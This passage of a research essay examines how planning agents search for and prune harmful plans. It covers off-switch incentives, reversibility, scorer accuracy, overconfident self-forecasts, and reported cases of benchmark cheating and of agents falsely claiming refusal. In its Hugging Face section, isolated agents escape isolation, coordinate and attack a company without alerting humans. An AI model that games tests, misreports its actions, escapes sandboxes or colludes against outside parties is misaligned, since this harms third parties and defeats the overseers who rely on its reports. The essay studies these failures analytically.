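In criticizing graders, Turner relied on Eliezer Yudkowsky's non-adversarial principle, a proposed rule for designing advanced AI systems. *Non-adversarial principle*, a page on the online AI alignment reference Arbital, defines it as the rule that people and the AI system should never come into conflict by design. The reasoning is that every computation inside the system results from its designers' choices, so they shouldn't run one that looks for ways to hurt them and rely on it to fail, just as they wouldn't build a toaster with a small refrigerator inside to cool the bread it heats.

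If designers try to keep an AI system off the internet only by removing its network connection, the system may still search for other ways to get online, and the designers are relying on having thought of everything it might find. It might send radio signals by timing its use of memory, or persuade somebody to connect it. The principle calls for a system that wouldn't search for a way out. Designers can still remove the connection as a fallback, just as a nuclear power station has a containment building although nobody plans for the core to melt.

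Arbital's *Directing, vs. limiting, vs. opposing* describes three ways to prevent harm. Directing an AI system means making it want the right thing in some area. Limiting it means keeping it from thinking or acting in areas where its designers haven't made it safe. Opposing it means trying to stop it from succeeding at something harmful that it would otherwise do.

Pruning can do any of these, depending on why the agent drops a branch.

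| How the laboratory prevents a false counter reading | Kind of measure |
|---|---|
| The agent wants finished simulations and drops the plan because it is worth only 40 | Directing |
| The agent doesn't generate plans that involve the counter's code | Limiting |
| The agent wants a high reading, and a separate filter deletes any plan it finds that writes to the counter | Opposing |

The filter in the last row may work for a long time, but the agent keeps looking for plans that produce a high reading, so it will eventually propose any method the filter doesn't recognize, such as making the job software report each simulation twice. Self-restraint is directing when the agent drops a search because it expects results that are bad by its own values, and limiting when the designers close off the area without depending on the agent's judgment. An agent that knows little about its own flaws needs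 more of the limiting kind.

Shah questioned whether direct values satisfy the principle. If we consider the people and the AI system together, the people are working to get its values right while it pursues whatever values it has, including any mistakes. He thought this kind of conflict was unavoidable whenever one party acts on another's behalf.

Harmful searches are also hard to separate from useful ones. Arbital gives the example of an AI system that looks for ways to fetch coffee. It can't fetch the coffee if someone switches it off, so a thorough search will include ways to prevent that. If its designers make it value having an off switch, it will still want nobody to press it. If they make it value being switched off whenever people want that, it will want to influence what people want.

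Keeping the system from thinking about the switch is difficult too, because an accurate model of the world includes the switch. The laboratory agent likewise has to know about the completion counter to read it, and it may learn how the counter works while investigating an ordinary fault in the queue. Arbital describes allowing useful searches without the harmful ones inside them as a major open problem.

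## Can the search do harm before any plan is carried out?

Checking finished plans is early enough only if the search itself does no harm. Simulating a burnt-out chip is usually harmless, but some agents search by trying steps in the real world and going back if a step turns out badly, so they can do damage while still comparing plans.

### Solving a problem and steering the world

In *Two senses of optimizer*, Joar Skalse separates two meanings of the word. A solver is a program that works out the answer to an optimization problem, such as the largest value of a formula under some constraints. A steerer is a system that keeps pushing its surroundings towards particular states, as people do. (Skalse's own labels are optimizer₁ and optimizer₂.)

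A system can run an optimization algorithm without steering its environment towards a particular outcome, or the reverse. A program for solving linear equations and inequalities, if connected to the controls of a game, probably wouldn't steer the game towards any particular outcome. A simple reinforcement learner that looks up its next action in a table learns to steer its game towards reward, but it runs no optimization algorithm internally.

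Skalse was criticizing a passage in Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* about software that plans its own search, deciding where to look and how to use its computing power. Bostrom suggests that the software might find a plan that begins with acquiring more computers and eliminating people who could interrupt it. Skalse objects that planning its own search only makes the software a strong solver, and that Bostrom doesn't explain why it would begin to steer. If Skalse is right, a powerful search inside the laboratory agent is not enough to show that the search will act on the laboratory.

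### The SAT solver dispute

A SAT solver takes a logical formula, such as "(A or B) and (not A or C)", and looks for true-or-false values of the variables that make the formula true. The laboratory could use one to find a timetable in which no two simulations need the same machine at once.

The commenter on Skalse's post who argued that even a formal solver may affect its surroundings gives SAT solvers as an example. He says that running one means running a computer whose physical states correspond to the formula's variables. The computer rearranges the matter it is in contact with, so in his view it is already a steerer, and keeping its effects inside the box is an engineering problem. He thinks some effects always leak out.

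His opponents reply that a huge computer could try every combination of values, making it an arbitrarily strong solver, without steering anything outside itself. It would warm the room, but steering requires systematically bringing about some state of the room. Skalse compares a computer that just solves linear problems very fast with one that also tries to stop people from turning it off, and points out that the first might even be the better solver.

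The first commenter can show that the SAT solver steers only if an outside effect can change what the search keeps. In an ordinary SAT solver it can't, because whether a set of values satisfies the formula doesn't depend on the temperature of the room. His opponents' argument assumes that the hardware follows the program faithfully and that the program scores candidates by calculation alone. One of them conceded that for some problems, evaluating a candidate may mean running a steerer.

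Another commenter describes an AI system that tries to get an answer quickly by finding and running the program that would produce it soonest. That program might make the computer emit radio waves, reach a nearby router, break into a bank account and buy faster hardware. The system would then have acted on the world as a step in its search. The commenter proposes scoring programs with a fixed estimate of their speed, so that buying hardware wouldn't improve the score.

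A solver can also do damage by accident. If the laboratory ran its SAT solver at full load on a machine with a weak fan, the chips might burn out even though nothing in the search favoured that result. A temperature limit would prevent this, and the designers could set one without knowing what the program was searching for.

### Programs that do not model themselves

In *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes looks for a design in which a powerful search could not turn into steering. He proposes a system that learns to predict data from the internet but has nothing in its world model marked as itself. If it runs on a supercomputer in Mexico, it may learn from the news that an AI project uses that supercomputer, but it never concludes that it is the project. People could ask it for the least improbable way that somebody cures cancer within ten years, then try the treatment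 themselves.

Byrnes argues that a program can steer only if it knows what it is doing, for example that it wrote a 0 into a certain register, and also knows that programmers will read the register and react. He would remove the first piece of knowledge, which he thinks would rule out manipulation and self-preservation.

The argument assumes that a system can learn an accurate model of the world without learning that it is part of that world. One commenter doubted this, because knowing that you affect events helps you predict them. He agreed that such a system would probably be safe but said nobody knew how to build one, or how to tell in advance whether they had succeeded. Byrnes corrected one of his examples in response and described the post as brainstorming.

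Another commenter pointed out that evolution has no model of itself either, yet behaves in some ways as if it were preserving itself and acquiring resources. Byrnes's design would prevent harm that a program plans, but a search can also find an effect in the outside world by accident and keep it because it scores well. Engineers have seen this happen in electronic hardware.

### Evolved circuits

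Thompson (1997), in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, used an evolutionary algorithm to design a circuit. Such an algorithm makes random changes to a set of designs, scores them, and produces the next set from the best ones. Thompson scored each design by loading it onto a chip that software can rewire and measuring its performance. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz square wave from a 10 kHz one, as *Evolution in Materio* explains in describing a similar experiment.

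*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) reports that the circuit the algorithm found worked only at the laboratory's temperature and relied on manufacturing peculiarities of that particular chip. Thompson disabled the elements outside the main circuit, expecting no effect, but the circuit needed some of them even though no wire connected them to it.

Bird and Layzell report a similar surprise in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*. They were trying to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal. According to the summary of their work in FoAM's *adaptive machines*, the search instead constructed a radio, which picked up a signal from its surroundings. Bird and Layzell argue that only physical systems in real environments, with parts that have no fixed role, can construct new sensors this way.

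Each algorithm changed some connections, measured the result and kept what scored well, so physical effects could influence the search through the measurements. Neither algorithm predicted anything, had a world model that included temperature or radio waves, or represented itself. The SAT solver's search includes no such measurement.

The circuits did no harm, but a search like this would be just as likely to keep a harmful effect if it raised the score. The algorithm also could not have used its own estimate to prune a dangerous design, because it had no estimate until it ran the design.

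### Where the check has to stand

*Going back to our roots* describes two ways that hardware designers search for a design. They can run the whole search in software and load only the best design onto the chip, or they can test every candidate on the chip. Software agents often search in a third way, by acting directly on the files or websites they are supposed to change.

| Where the agent tries its ideas | When the check must happen | What it must predict |
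|---|---|---|
| In a simulation | Before the chosen plan leaves the simulation | What the plan will do in the real world |
| On real test equipment | Before each test | What the candidate will do to the equipment while it runs |
| In the world itself | Before each step | What the step will change, and whether the agent can change it back |

The main danger with a simulation is that the real equipment behaves differently. Designers who test on real equipment can use a chip they are willing to lose, but an agent that searches by acting has no spare copy of what it acts on unless somebody makes one.

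Suppose the laboratory agent raises the clock speeds "to see", intending to go back to the old settings and reorder the queue. If the danger comes in the first few minutes, this short trial already carries the full 10% risk. Even if the trial loses no computing time, its expected utility is

$$0.9 \times 80 + 0.1 \times (-1000) = 72 - 100 = -28$$

which is worse than the −14.5 for overclocking all night. The agent has taken the whole risk and then given up the extra simulations. Dropping the branch after the trial does not prune the danger, because the trial was the dangerous part.

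If the risk is instead spread evenly over eight hours, a one-hour trial has about a 1.3% chance of destroying the machines. The agent learns little if they survive, because they would survive the hour 98.7% of the time if the risk per night is 10% and 99.9% of the time if it is 0.5%. The agent might learn more from a temperature reading, but a detailed thermal simulation could provide an estimate without risking the machines.

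An agent that searches by acting also takes on the risks of the plans it rejects. In a simulation, it can examine ten clock settings and bear only the risk of the one it chooses. If it tries all ten on the real machines and each has an independent 2% chance of destroying them, the chance of losing the machines is $1 - 0.98^{10}$, or about 18%, even though each setting is within the laboratory's 2% limit.

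### Agents that search by acting

*BEAP-Agent* (2026) describes an agent that explores a graphical interface as a tree, where each action leads from one page to another. When the agent has tried everything on a page, it returns to the nearest earlier page with something left to try. This works only if the agent can actually return to that page. *Planarian* (2026) argues that agents which try alternatives need a way to branch and restore the machine's state, so that the side effects of an old plan don't interfere with the next one.

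*WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025) criticizes earlier tree-search agents for treating every action as reversible, when submitting a form or deleting an item may be permanent. Before acting, its agent flags most button clicks and uses of the Enter key as potentially destructive, unless a button's label suggests something harmless such as "search". After acting, it examines the messages the browser sent to the website. If they suggest a permanent change, the agent discards all the earlier pages from its search tree and starts a new tree from the current page.

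The agent tries reversible actions first and puts off destructive ones. This is sensible because the check is rough, and only about 37% of the actions it flagged were destructive. If the agent pruned every flagged action, most of the actions it cut would be non-destructive, and it could never submit a form that the task required. The checks can also miss destructive actions. They treat links as safe and requests to fetch a page as harmless, so a link that deletes a record through such a request would pass both.

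Dihan and colleagues tested the agent with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on simulated websites. It completed 54.6% of 812 tasks, and it went back at least once in about 40% of those it completed. They also tested it on a set of 155 tasks, adding its parts one at a time.

| Version of the agent | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Considers several actions, without tree search | 54.8% |
| Adds plain tree search | 51.6% |
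| Adds handling of destructive actions and easier returns to earlier pages | 51.6% |
| Adds a rule for choosing actions that favours safe ones early | 58.7% |
| Adds a rehearsal of each return in a separate browser tab | 60.0% |

Plain tree search made the agent slightly worse, though by only five tasks. Handling destructive actions helped only when the agent also changed its search order. These figures count completed tasks, not unwanted changes to the websites. The check after each action keeps the search from relying on pages that no longer exist, but it comes too late to protect the website. In the laboratory, it would detect the changed clock settings only after the chips had burned out.

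*Revisable by Design* (2026) makes the general point by classifying actions. Some change nothing, some can be exactly reversed, some can only be compensated for at a penalty, and some can be neither reversed nor compensated for. Once an agent has taken a step it cannot exactly undo, a better planner or language model cannot remove the penalty. The paper recommends changing the tools, for example by making actions reversible by default, or postponing the irreversible steps. A better planner can still help beforehand by choosing a path with fewer such steps.

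*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts 536 tools that language-model agents can use into five classes by how fully their effects can be reversed. The least recoverable class contains 115 tools, or 21.5%. That share rises to 56.7% if we exclude the 333 tools in the safest class, which covers actions such as reading data. The labels are drafts, and the percentages describe the tools available, not how often agents use them. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the ratings with help from an AI system, he agreed with only 75 and rated 67 of the tools as harder to reverse than their labels indicated.

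Part of the difficulty is that changes can be hard to undo exactly. By Waghmare and Sufi's definition, an agent can restore something exactly only if it has a full record of the earlier state, has the authority to write that state back, and acts before any outsider has seen or used the change. In their experiments, restoring a saved copy of a file erased work that somebody else had added after the agent's edit. The documented way to undo a commit in Git, a system for tracking versions of files, also failed to restore a merge that had been in progress.

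Even reading can have irreversible effects, because an agent that fetches a web page may reveal private data in the address it requests. Waghmare and Sufi applied different approval rules to recordings of 29 successful attacks on an agent. A rule based on whether an action reads or writes would have required approval for the harmful action in 18 cases. A second rule, which also treated outgoing requests as irreversible once the agent had read data, would have required approval in all 29, unless the destination was on an approved list. Across 1,209 harmless runs, the second rule required 1,904 approvals, only nine more than the first. Nobody reran the agents with the second rule in place, so the result doesn't show how much harm it would have prevented.

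An agent must ask before it takes an irreversible step. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether language-model agents know when not to act, found that some agents took an irreversible action and then claimed to have refused.

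## How well do current language-model agents judge their own plans?

An agent can ask permission before an irreversible step only if it recognizes the step as irreversible. In language-model agents, the model often makes that judgment itself, and the step may be one it has just proposed.

### One model in three roles

A language model continues whatever text it receives, so a programmer can change its role by changing the question. The model acts as the plan generator when asked for the next step, as the world model when asked what would happen after that step, and as the evaluator when asked whether the plan is correct. The program can then use the probability of the answer "Yes" as the plan's score.

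*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) found that large models were often well calibrated when asked, in a suitable format, whether their own answers were true. *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao et al., 2023) used a model to both propose and rate partial solutions in a tree search.

A model that proposes plans, predicts their outcomes and evaluates them can make the same mistake in all three roles. If its training text contained little about how chips fail, it may propose raising the clock speeds of the laboratory's computers, predict a productive night and then approve the plan. Asking it again in a different role adds a check only if the new question leads it to use relevant information that it didn't use before.

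### One search, step by step

Step-level beam search is a simple, widely used method that *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) describes for mathematics problems. Suppose the laboratory agent uses it with six candidates and keeps two at a time. The model writes six possible first steps, and the scorer rates them.

| First step | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
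| Raise the clock speeds | 0.84 | Keep |
| Sort the jobs by length | 0.80 | Keep |
| Group the jobs by memory use | 0.74 | Prune |
| Restart the idle machines | 0.66 | Prune |
| Read the counter's code | 0.52 | Prune |
| Shut down and replace the weak fan | 0.41 | Prune |

The model then writes three continuations for each of the two steps the program kept, which makes six candidates again. The scorer rates them, the program keeps the best two, and the process repeats until both plans are complete.

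Unlike branch and bound, this pruning isn't sound, because the score of 0.41 is not an upper bound. Beam search permanently drops the earlier plan that replaced the fan and went on to finish 90 simulations.

*When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?* (Chen, White and colleagues, 2024) uses a version that looks further ahead. To rate a step, the model writes several complete plans that begin with it, and the program gives the step the highest of their scores. The program also keeps the lower-rated partial plans so it can return to them. Looking ahead would help with the fan, because some of the completed plans would show the later gain. But taking the highest score exposes every step to the optimizer's curse, since a step can rank first because the scorer overrated just one of its completions.

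Developers can also train a separate scorer instead of asking "Is this correct?" A process reward model is a scorer trained to rate the intermediate steps of a solution, whereas an ordinary reward model rates only the finished answer. People can label the steps by hand, which takes a lot of work, or a program can estimate a step's value by running many continuations from it and counting how many reach the right answer. *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) describes scorers that write out their reasoning before giving a rating and can review it up to three times.

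Counting how many continuations succeed works for labeling steps in arithmetic. To label a step like "raise the clock speeds" the same way, the laboratory would have to try the continuations on its own machines and risk damaging them, or trust a simulator.

### How accurate the scorer has to be

Chen and colleagues measured how accurate a scorer must be before tree search is worth using instead of re-ranking, a simpler method in which the model writes a few complete answers and takes the one with the highest score. Their tasks were writing database queries and writing short programs to solve school mathematics problems. Because they knew the right answers, they could build an artificial scorer that gave the correct rating with a chosen probability and the opposite rating otherwise.

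Tree search did worse than re-ranking when the artificial scorer was right no more than 80% of the time, and did better only when the scorer's accuracy reached about 90%. A third method, in which the model revises its answer in response to the scores, usually did no better than re-ranking until the scorer was perfect. Tree search also took at least 10 to 20 times as long as the other two methods.

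A search needs a better scorer partly because it uses the scorer many times. Suppose the laboratory agent makes ten choices in a row, it can't repair a wrong choice, and the scorer's errors are independent.

| Scorer is right at each step | All ten choices are right |
|---|---|
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 98% | 82% |

Real searches tolerate more errors, because they keep several paths and some wrong steps do no harm. Re-ranking needs only one good judgment of finished plans, which are usually easier to assess than partial ones.

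The language models that Chen and colleagues tried as scorers mostly fell short of the 90% accuracy the search needed. Given one correct and one wrong program, GPT-4 Turbo rated the correct one higher 94% of the time on the mathematics problems, but only about 76% of the time on each of two sets of database queries. The smaller open models scored between 45% and 70%. These models are old, and current ones would probably do better on the same tasks. The 90% figure comes from these tasks and this search method, so it's a rough guide to what other searches need.

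Feedback from the environment raised the scorer's accuracy by up to 30 percentage points on the database queries and 8 on the mathematics. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) similarly found that GPT-4 did worse on puzzles and planning problems when it criticized its own answers, and better when a reliable external program checked them. These results suggest that in the laboratory, a temperature reading or a thermal simulation will improve the agent's judgment more than asking the model whether it is sure.

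### What happens as the search widens

*More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026) cites an early result in which using a trained verifier to score many answers and choose among them helped as much as making the model 30 times larger. But the paper also derives a limit beyond which extra candidates lower the quality of the result. That limit depends on the scorer's signal-to-noise ratio.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, first rose and then fell as the program chose among more answers. Gao and colleagues had found the same pattern in best-of-$n$ sampling. In the 2026 paper, accuracy kept improving when the program marked down answers that were unusual for the scorer.

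One way to widen a search is to keep more paths at each step. *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (2026) shows that a search which keeps only one path loses the good path as soon as one bad path outscores it, while a search that keeps $w$ paths loses it only when $w$ bad paths do.

| Bad candidates per step | Paths kept | Good path survives one step | Good path survives ten steps |
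|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 36% | 0.004% |
| 20 | 2 | 74% | 5% |
| 20 | 4 | 98% | 85% |
| 100 | 4 | 26% | 0.0001% |

Keeping more paths makes the search less likely to drop the good one. Proposing more candidates while keeping the same number of paths makes that loss more likely, because the scorer may overrate any of the extra candidates. Real errors aren't independent, and a scorer that consistently overrates overclocking could fill all four places with versions of it.

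In some cases, no practical width is enough. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) constructs problems in which beam search throws away the right first step unless its width grows exponentially with the length of the solution. In one, a search over 40 steps fails at every width up to 524,288. These are worst cases built to defeat beam search, and ordinary problems may be much easier.

Adding a safety filter doesn't remove the difficulty if the filter is also learned. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) studies a program that discards answers with a poor safety score and then picks the remaining answer with the highest reward score. Errors in the safety score let unsafe answers through, and errors in the reward score can then give one of them the highest score. The check that missed one dangerous plan in a hundred was used in the same way.

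This matters more in some cases than in others. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested robot-control models that chose among candidate actions using a verifier with one of three kinds of error. The table gives the results over all 60 cases.

| | Safe completions | Safety violations |
|---|---|---|
| One candidate | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| 75 candidates, faulty verifier | 47.0% | 9.1% |
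| 75 candidates, perfect verifier | 49.8% | 4.5% |

On average, the wide search was still slightly safer with a faulty verifier, but it gained only about a fifth of the safety that a perfect verifier would have provided. In some groups of tasks, considering more candidates led to more violations. Going from 30 candidates to 75 raised violations from 10% to 18% in one group, and going from 30 to 50 raised them from 4% to 16% in another. The researchers picked out those groups because the effect was strong there.

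Designers can limit the damage by tuning how strongly the search optimizes its utility estimates. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, optimizing an imperfect score too far lowers true quality, and it offers a way to find the best stopping point. But the tuning needs some measure of true quality, which designers may not have for a plan that might destroy hardware.

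### Forecasts of their own success

An agent choosing between plans also needs to know how likely it is to carry out each one successfully. Current models are usually too optimistic. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) asked agents for the probability of success before, during and after a task. Some agents that succeeded 22% of the time predicted a 77% success rate.

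Errors of that size can reverse a decision. Suppose the expanded laboratory could finish 120 simulations if the agent successfully rewrote the scheduling software, and none if the rewrite failed. At a 77% chance of success, the rewrite would yield an average of about 92 simulations, which is better than reordering the queue, but at 22% it would yield only about 26, which is worse.

*Blind Spots* (2026) compares models on command-line tasks. Each model estimated its chance of success from the task description alone, before taking any action.

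| Model | Predicted minus actual success, easier tasks | Harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 13 points | 15 points |
| Tmax-9B | 22 points | 24 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 38 points | 41 points |

The models predicted lower success on the harder tasks, but their predictions fell by less than their success rates. The large model was the least overconfident of the three, which fits the pattern in *Blind Spots* but doesn't establish that size alone improves calibration. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), every model tested overestimated its success on single-step tasks. More capable Claude models tended to be less overconfident, but the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend.

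Recalibration can fix a constant excess of optimism. But if an agent gives every plan a 77% chance of success and recalibration lowers every estimate to 22%, the estimates still don't show which plans to drop. Pruning requires discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to the plans that will succeed. Most of the models in the 2025 work did better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they could solve from the ones they couldn't, so their forecasts contain some useful information even when the probabilities are too high.

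More information doesn't always improve an agent's forecasts. Kaddour and colleagues found that agents tended to be better at telling successes from failures before they started a task than when they reviewed their finished work, though the difference wasn't always statistically significant. Agents were best calibrated when asked to look for bugs. An agent may find a plan convincing because it has just completed it, and asking what is wrong with the plan seems to counteract this.

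Training can also help. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter agent that was rewarded for stating a confidence that matched the eventual result. It learned to recognize earlier which tasks it would fail, without becoming worse at them. It did not learn to tell which of several attempts at the same task would fail. This is a serious limitation for a planner, because choosing among plans for one night's laboratory work means comparing attempts at the same task.

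### Forecasts of harm

Predicting whether a plan will succeed is different from predicting whether it will cause harm. An agent may correctly predict that it can delete a folder but fail to predict that somebody needs it. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested how well seven models could forecast rule violations. The models were given recordings of agents carrying out digital workflows and simulated household tasks, and had to say whether the next action, or one several actions later, would be risky.

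The models' overall accuracy was often fairly high even though they missed many of the risky cases. This can happen when risky actions are rare. If 50 of 1,000 actions are risky and a model flags 15 of them with no false alarms, it is right 96.5% of the time but misses 70% of the risky actions. High accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a model can be trusted to prune dangerous plans, and some models with lower accuracy detected risks more consistently.

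Several models detected a much smaller share of risks after the first action. One likely reason is that errors build up over imagined steps, a problem that the survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) describes. The test was also demanding because a model had to guess the agent's second and third actions to forecast the risk of the fourth, and the correct answer came from the one recorded course of events.

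### Agents that predict consequences before acting

Despite these weaknesses, several groups have built agents that check the predicted consequences of an action before taking it. In *R-WoM* (2025), one model proposes several actions on a computer and a world model predicts several steps ahead for each. This is meant to let the agent complete tasks without trying out actions that would be hard to undo. *SafePred* (2026) applies the same idea to safety. A language model predicts the immediate and later risks of an action, and the agent uses the prediction to revise the action or its whole plan. *SeerGuard* (2026) does this for agents that operate phones, and also screens the user's instructions.

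*SafePred* reports that predictions from world models of several sizes made agents safer, including predictions from a small model trained on a larger one's output. Its failure analysis found that the model's reasoning and the quality of the written safety policy limited the method. If the policy didn't mention the temperature limiter, for example, an agent could predict the limiter's removal perfectly and still find no reason to reject the plan.

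Zhao and colleagues tested whether the predictions themselves caused such gains. They ran four models as agents under three arrangements. In the first, the agent had no outside predictions. In the second, it could request a prediction but was free to ignore it. In the third, a guard checked each eligible action and sent it back for revision if the predicted risk was too high. For example, if an agent were about to publish a report that still contained private names, the guard would block the step, give the reason, and check the edited version before allowing it.

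The optional predictions made little difference. On the digital workflows, the safety score changed by −3.4 to +2.6 points out of 100, depending on the model. Agents asked for a prediction in only 25% to 47% of those tasks. They usually changed their action afterwards, but the new action was seldom safer. In the household tasks, GPT-5.6 Terra never asked for a prediction.

The compulsory guard had a clearer effect on the digital workflows.

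| Model | Safety score without guard | With guard | Completion score without guard | With guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 72.5 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 85.2 |

The safety score measures how well an agent kept to limits on tools, data and the flow of information. It gives partial credit, so a gain of ten points doesn't mean ten fewer harmful acts in a hundred. All four agents became safer by this measure, but two of them did noticeably less useful work, and the guarded agents used about six times as many tokens.

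On the household tasks, the share of runs that were both successful and confirmed safe rose from 20% to 33% for Gemini. It fell for the other three agents, including from 28% to 21% for GLM. The task completion rate also fell by about 4 percentage points for three of the four agents. The guard's effect therefore depends heavily on the model and the kind of task.

Zhao and colleagues then changed the information the guard gave the Qwen agent on the digital workflows. They replaced the forecasts with irrelevant text or reversed them. They also tried a version that ran each proposed action in a separate copy of the environment and reported the actual result.

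| Feedback from the guard | Safety score | Completion score |
|---|---|---|
| No guard | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Normal forecasts | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Irrelevant text | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Reversed forecasts | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| Result of a trial in a copy | 84.7 | 78.3 |

The agent got its best safety score when its forecasts were the reverse of the truth, because it then accomplished almost nothing. A laboratory agent that did nothing would also break very few rules. Safety scores are therefore hard to interpret without completion scores, and some of the safety gain in this kind of system may come only from obstructing the agent's work. The normal forecasts seem to do more than that, since they raised safety by eight points and lowered completion by only about one.

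The last row is more surprising because real results are more reliable than forecasts, yet they made the agent no safer. A trial shows only the immediate effect of one action, and the agent may still do something harmful later. So better prediction of the next step alone would not have fixed this agent. In some of the written records, the agents took a forecast of zero risk as reassurance and went ahead with an action they had already prepared, without checking further.

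### Missing the danger, or seeing it and going ahead

Two laboratory agents might both raise the clock speeds, which carries a 10% risk of damage. The first estimates the risk at 1% and would not have raised them if its estimate had been correct. The second estimates the risk correctly but raises them anyway, because its utility depends only on the counter's reading in the morning. A better thermal model would therefore stop only the first agent.

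Test scores often don't show whether an agent that cheated regarded what it did as cheating. For example, in *InferenceBench* (2026), coding agents tried to make a language model run faster, and one using GPT-5.3 Codex reported 118 million tokens per second. The figure was absurd, and the run appears from its records to have subverted the measurement. The run also barely passed a separate test of answer quality, with 122 correct answers when it needed 121.6.

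Some evidence suggests that agents don't always foresee what they are exploiting. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) trained models by reinforcement learning in 72 simulated systems of rules, such as financial or immigration regulations. In 32 of these systems, they restored loopholes that real authorities had closed. Nobody told the models to look for loopholes, but their strategies matched 61% of the historical fixes.

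When Liu and colleagues showed the model pairs of plans, it couldn't reliably predict which would score higher. It had found the loopholes through repeated feedback instead. Such an agent would struggle to use its own forecasts to prune exploitative plans. Asking a model to criticize its own strategies often closed only the shallow loopholes, and the models rarely refused to exploit them because they had only been asked to get a good result.

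Other evidence suggests that models can recognize their own cheating as unwanted. An early sign came in 2025, when METR found that o3 could say the user wouldn't want it to cheat. METR (2026) reported in June that it had detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR defined cheating as exploiting a fault in the test or using a method that the task forbade. In its documentation for the model, OpenAI also acknowledges cases of cheating (Buntz, 2026).

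METR estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. The cheating was frequent enough to make this estimate unreliable.

| How METR treats the cheating | Estimated task length |
|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours |

METR regards none of the three as a robust measurement. It also notes that the wording of the tasks and prompts can affect how often a model cheats, so the result doesn't show how often models cheat in ordinary use. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

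### The Hugging Face incident

The most detailed evidence comes from July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well agents could exploit weaknesses in software. Some tasks were impossible because of mistakes in the test. Agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) drew on about 1,300 records of what the agents did and wrote as they worked.

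The agents often wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. METR found no case in which an agent concluded that the attack was an intended part of the test. Yet over 90% of the 533 agents already using the message board quickly took part. One concluded that they should continue, explaining that its task was impossible and that its peers were doing the same.

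A few agents did drop harmful steps. One recognized the activity as malicious and did not take part. Another kept using stolen access but decided not to delete or restart the company's machines. A third considered emailing the owner of a private dataset, asked the other agents for permission, and dropped the idea when one objected that it would be deceptive. These models could therefore judge a plan harmful and prune it, but they rarely did. In a few records, an agent considered alerting a human, but none of these agents did so.

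The agents pruned more readily to protect their own results. One prepared an experiment on the scoring system, then abandoned it after estimating that it would help in fewer than 5% of cases, with perhaps more than a 20% risk of ruining the agent's own task. That is a sensible use of expected utility, but the estimate counted only the effect on the task. Other agents, however, were willing to fail their own tasks to help the group.

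Much of the effort also rested on a mistaken prediction. Within hours, the agents had worked out answers that would have passed the test, but they didn't submit them because they believed a scorer would read their records and reject answers obtained by cheating. According to METR, OpenAI had no such check, so the agents could have passed at once by submitting those answers. Most of the agents whose motives METR examined joined the attack at least partly to learn about the scorer, so they misjudged its usefulness even though they recognized that it was wrong.

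METR's evidence for these conclusions is limited. The investigators had six days and relied on AI systems, which they describe as often unreliable, to read most of the material. They checked only 10 to 30 records at a time for signs that agents understood their behaviour was unintended. The records also came from agents that had found the message board, out of tens of thousands OpenAI had launched, so the 90% figure doesn't apply to the rest.

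### What written reasoning can establish

Much of this evidence is text that a model wrote before it acted, and the text may not match the computation that produced the action. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues biased models towards particular answers, and the models gave plausible explanations that didn't mention the bias.

An agent that writes "this is outside the scope of my task" and then continues is unlikely to have lacked the relevant information. It produced that judgment itself, and the words remain in the text it uses to choose its next action. Its stated reason for continuing is weaker evidence of why it did so. "Peers are doing it" might have caused the agent to continue, or the agent might have continued regardless and supplied the reason afterwards. If an agent writes nothing about harm, it may have overlooked the harm or noticed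 it without mentioning it.

Experiments can test more directly whether an agent's written reasoning affects its choices. Zhao and colleagues changed the forecasts and found that much of the safety gain remained when their content was useless, whatever the agent wrote about it. A similar experiment could alter the agent's own reasoning, for example by deleting the sentence that calls a plan harmful and rerunning the agent from that point. If the agent acts the same way, the sentence probably wasn't influencing its choice.

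Training can make a model's written reasoning less informative. METR approved of OpenAI's practice of not training its models on their written reasoning, because such training could teach them to leave out whatever gets penalized. METR therefore considered the open misbehaviour of GPT-5.6 Sol somewhat reassuring, as a sign that OpenAI would also notice more serious problems. If a later model wrote nothing suspicious, METR would have to work out whether it had stopped making harmful plans or had learned not to write them down.
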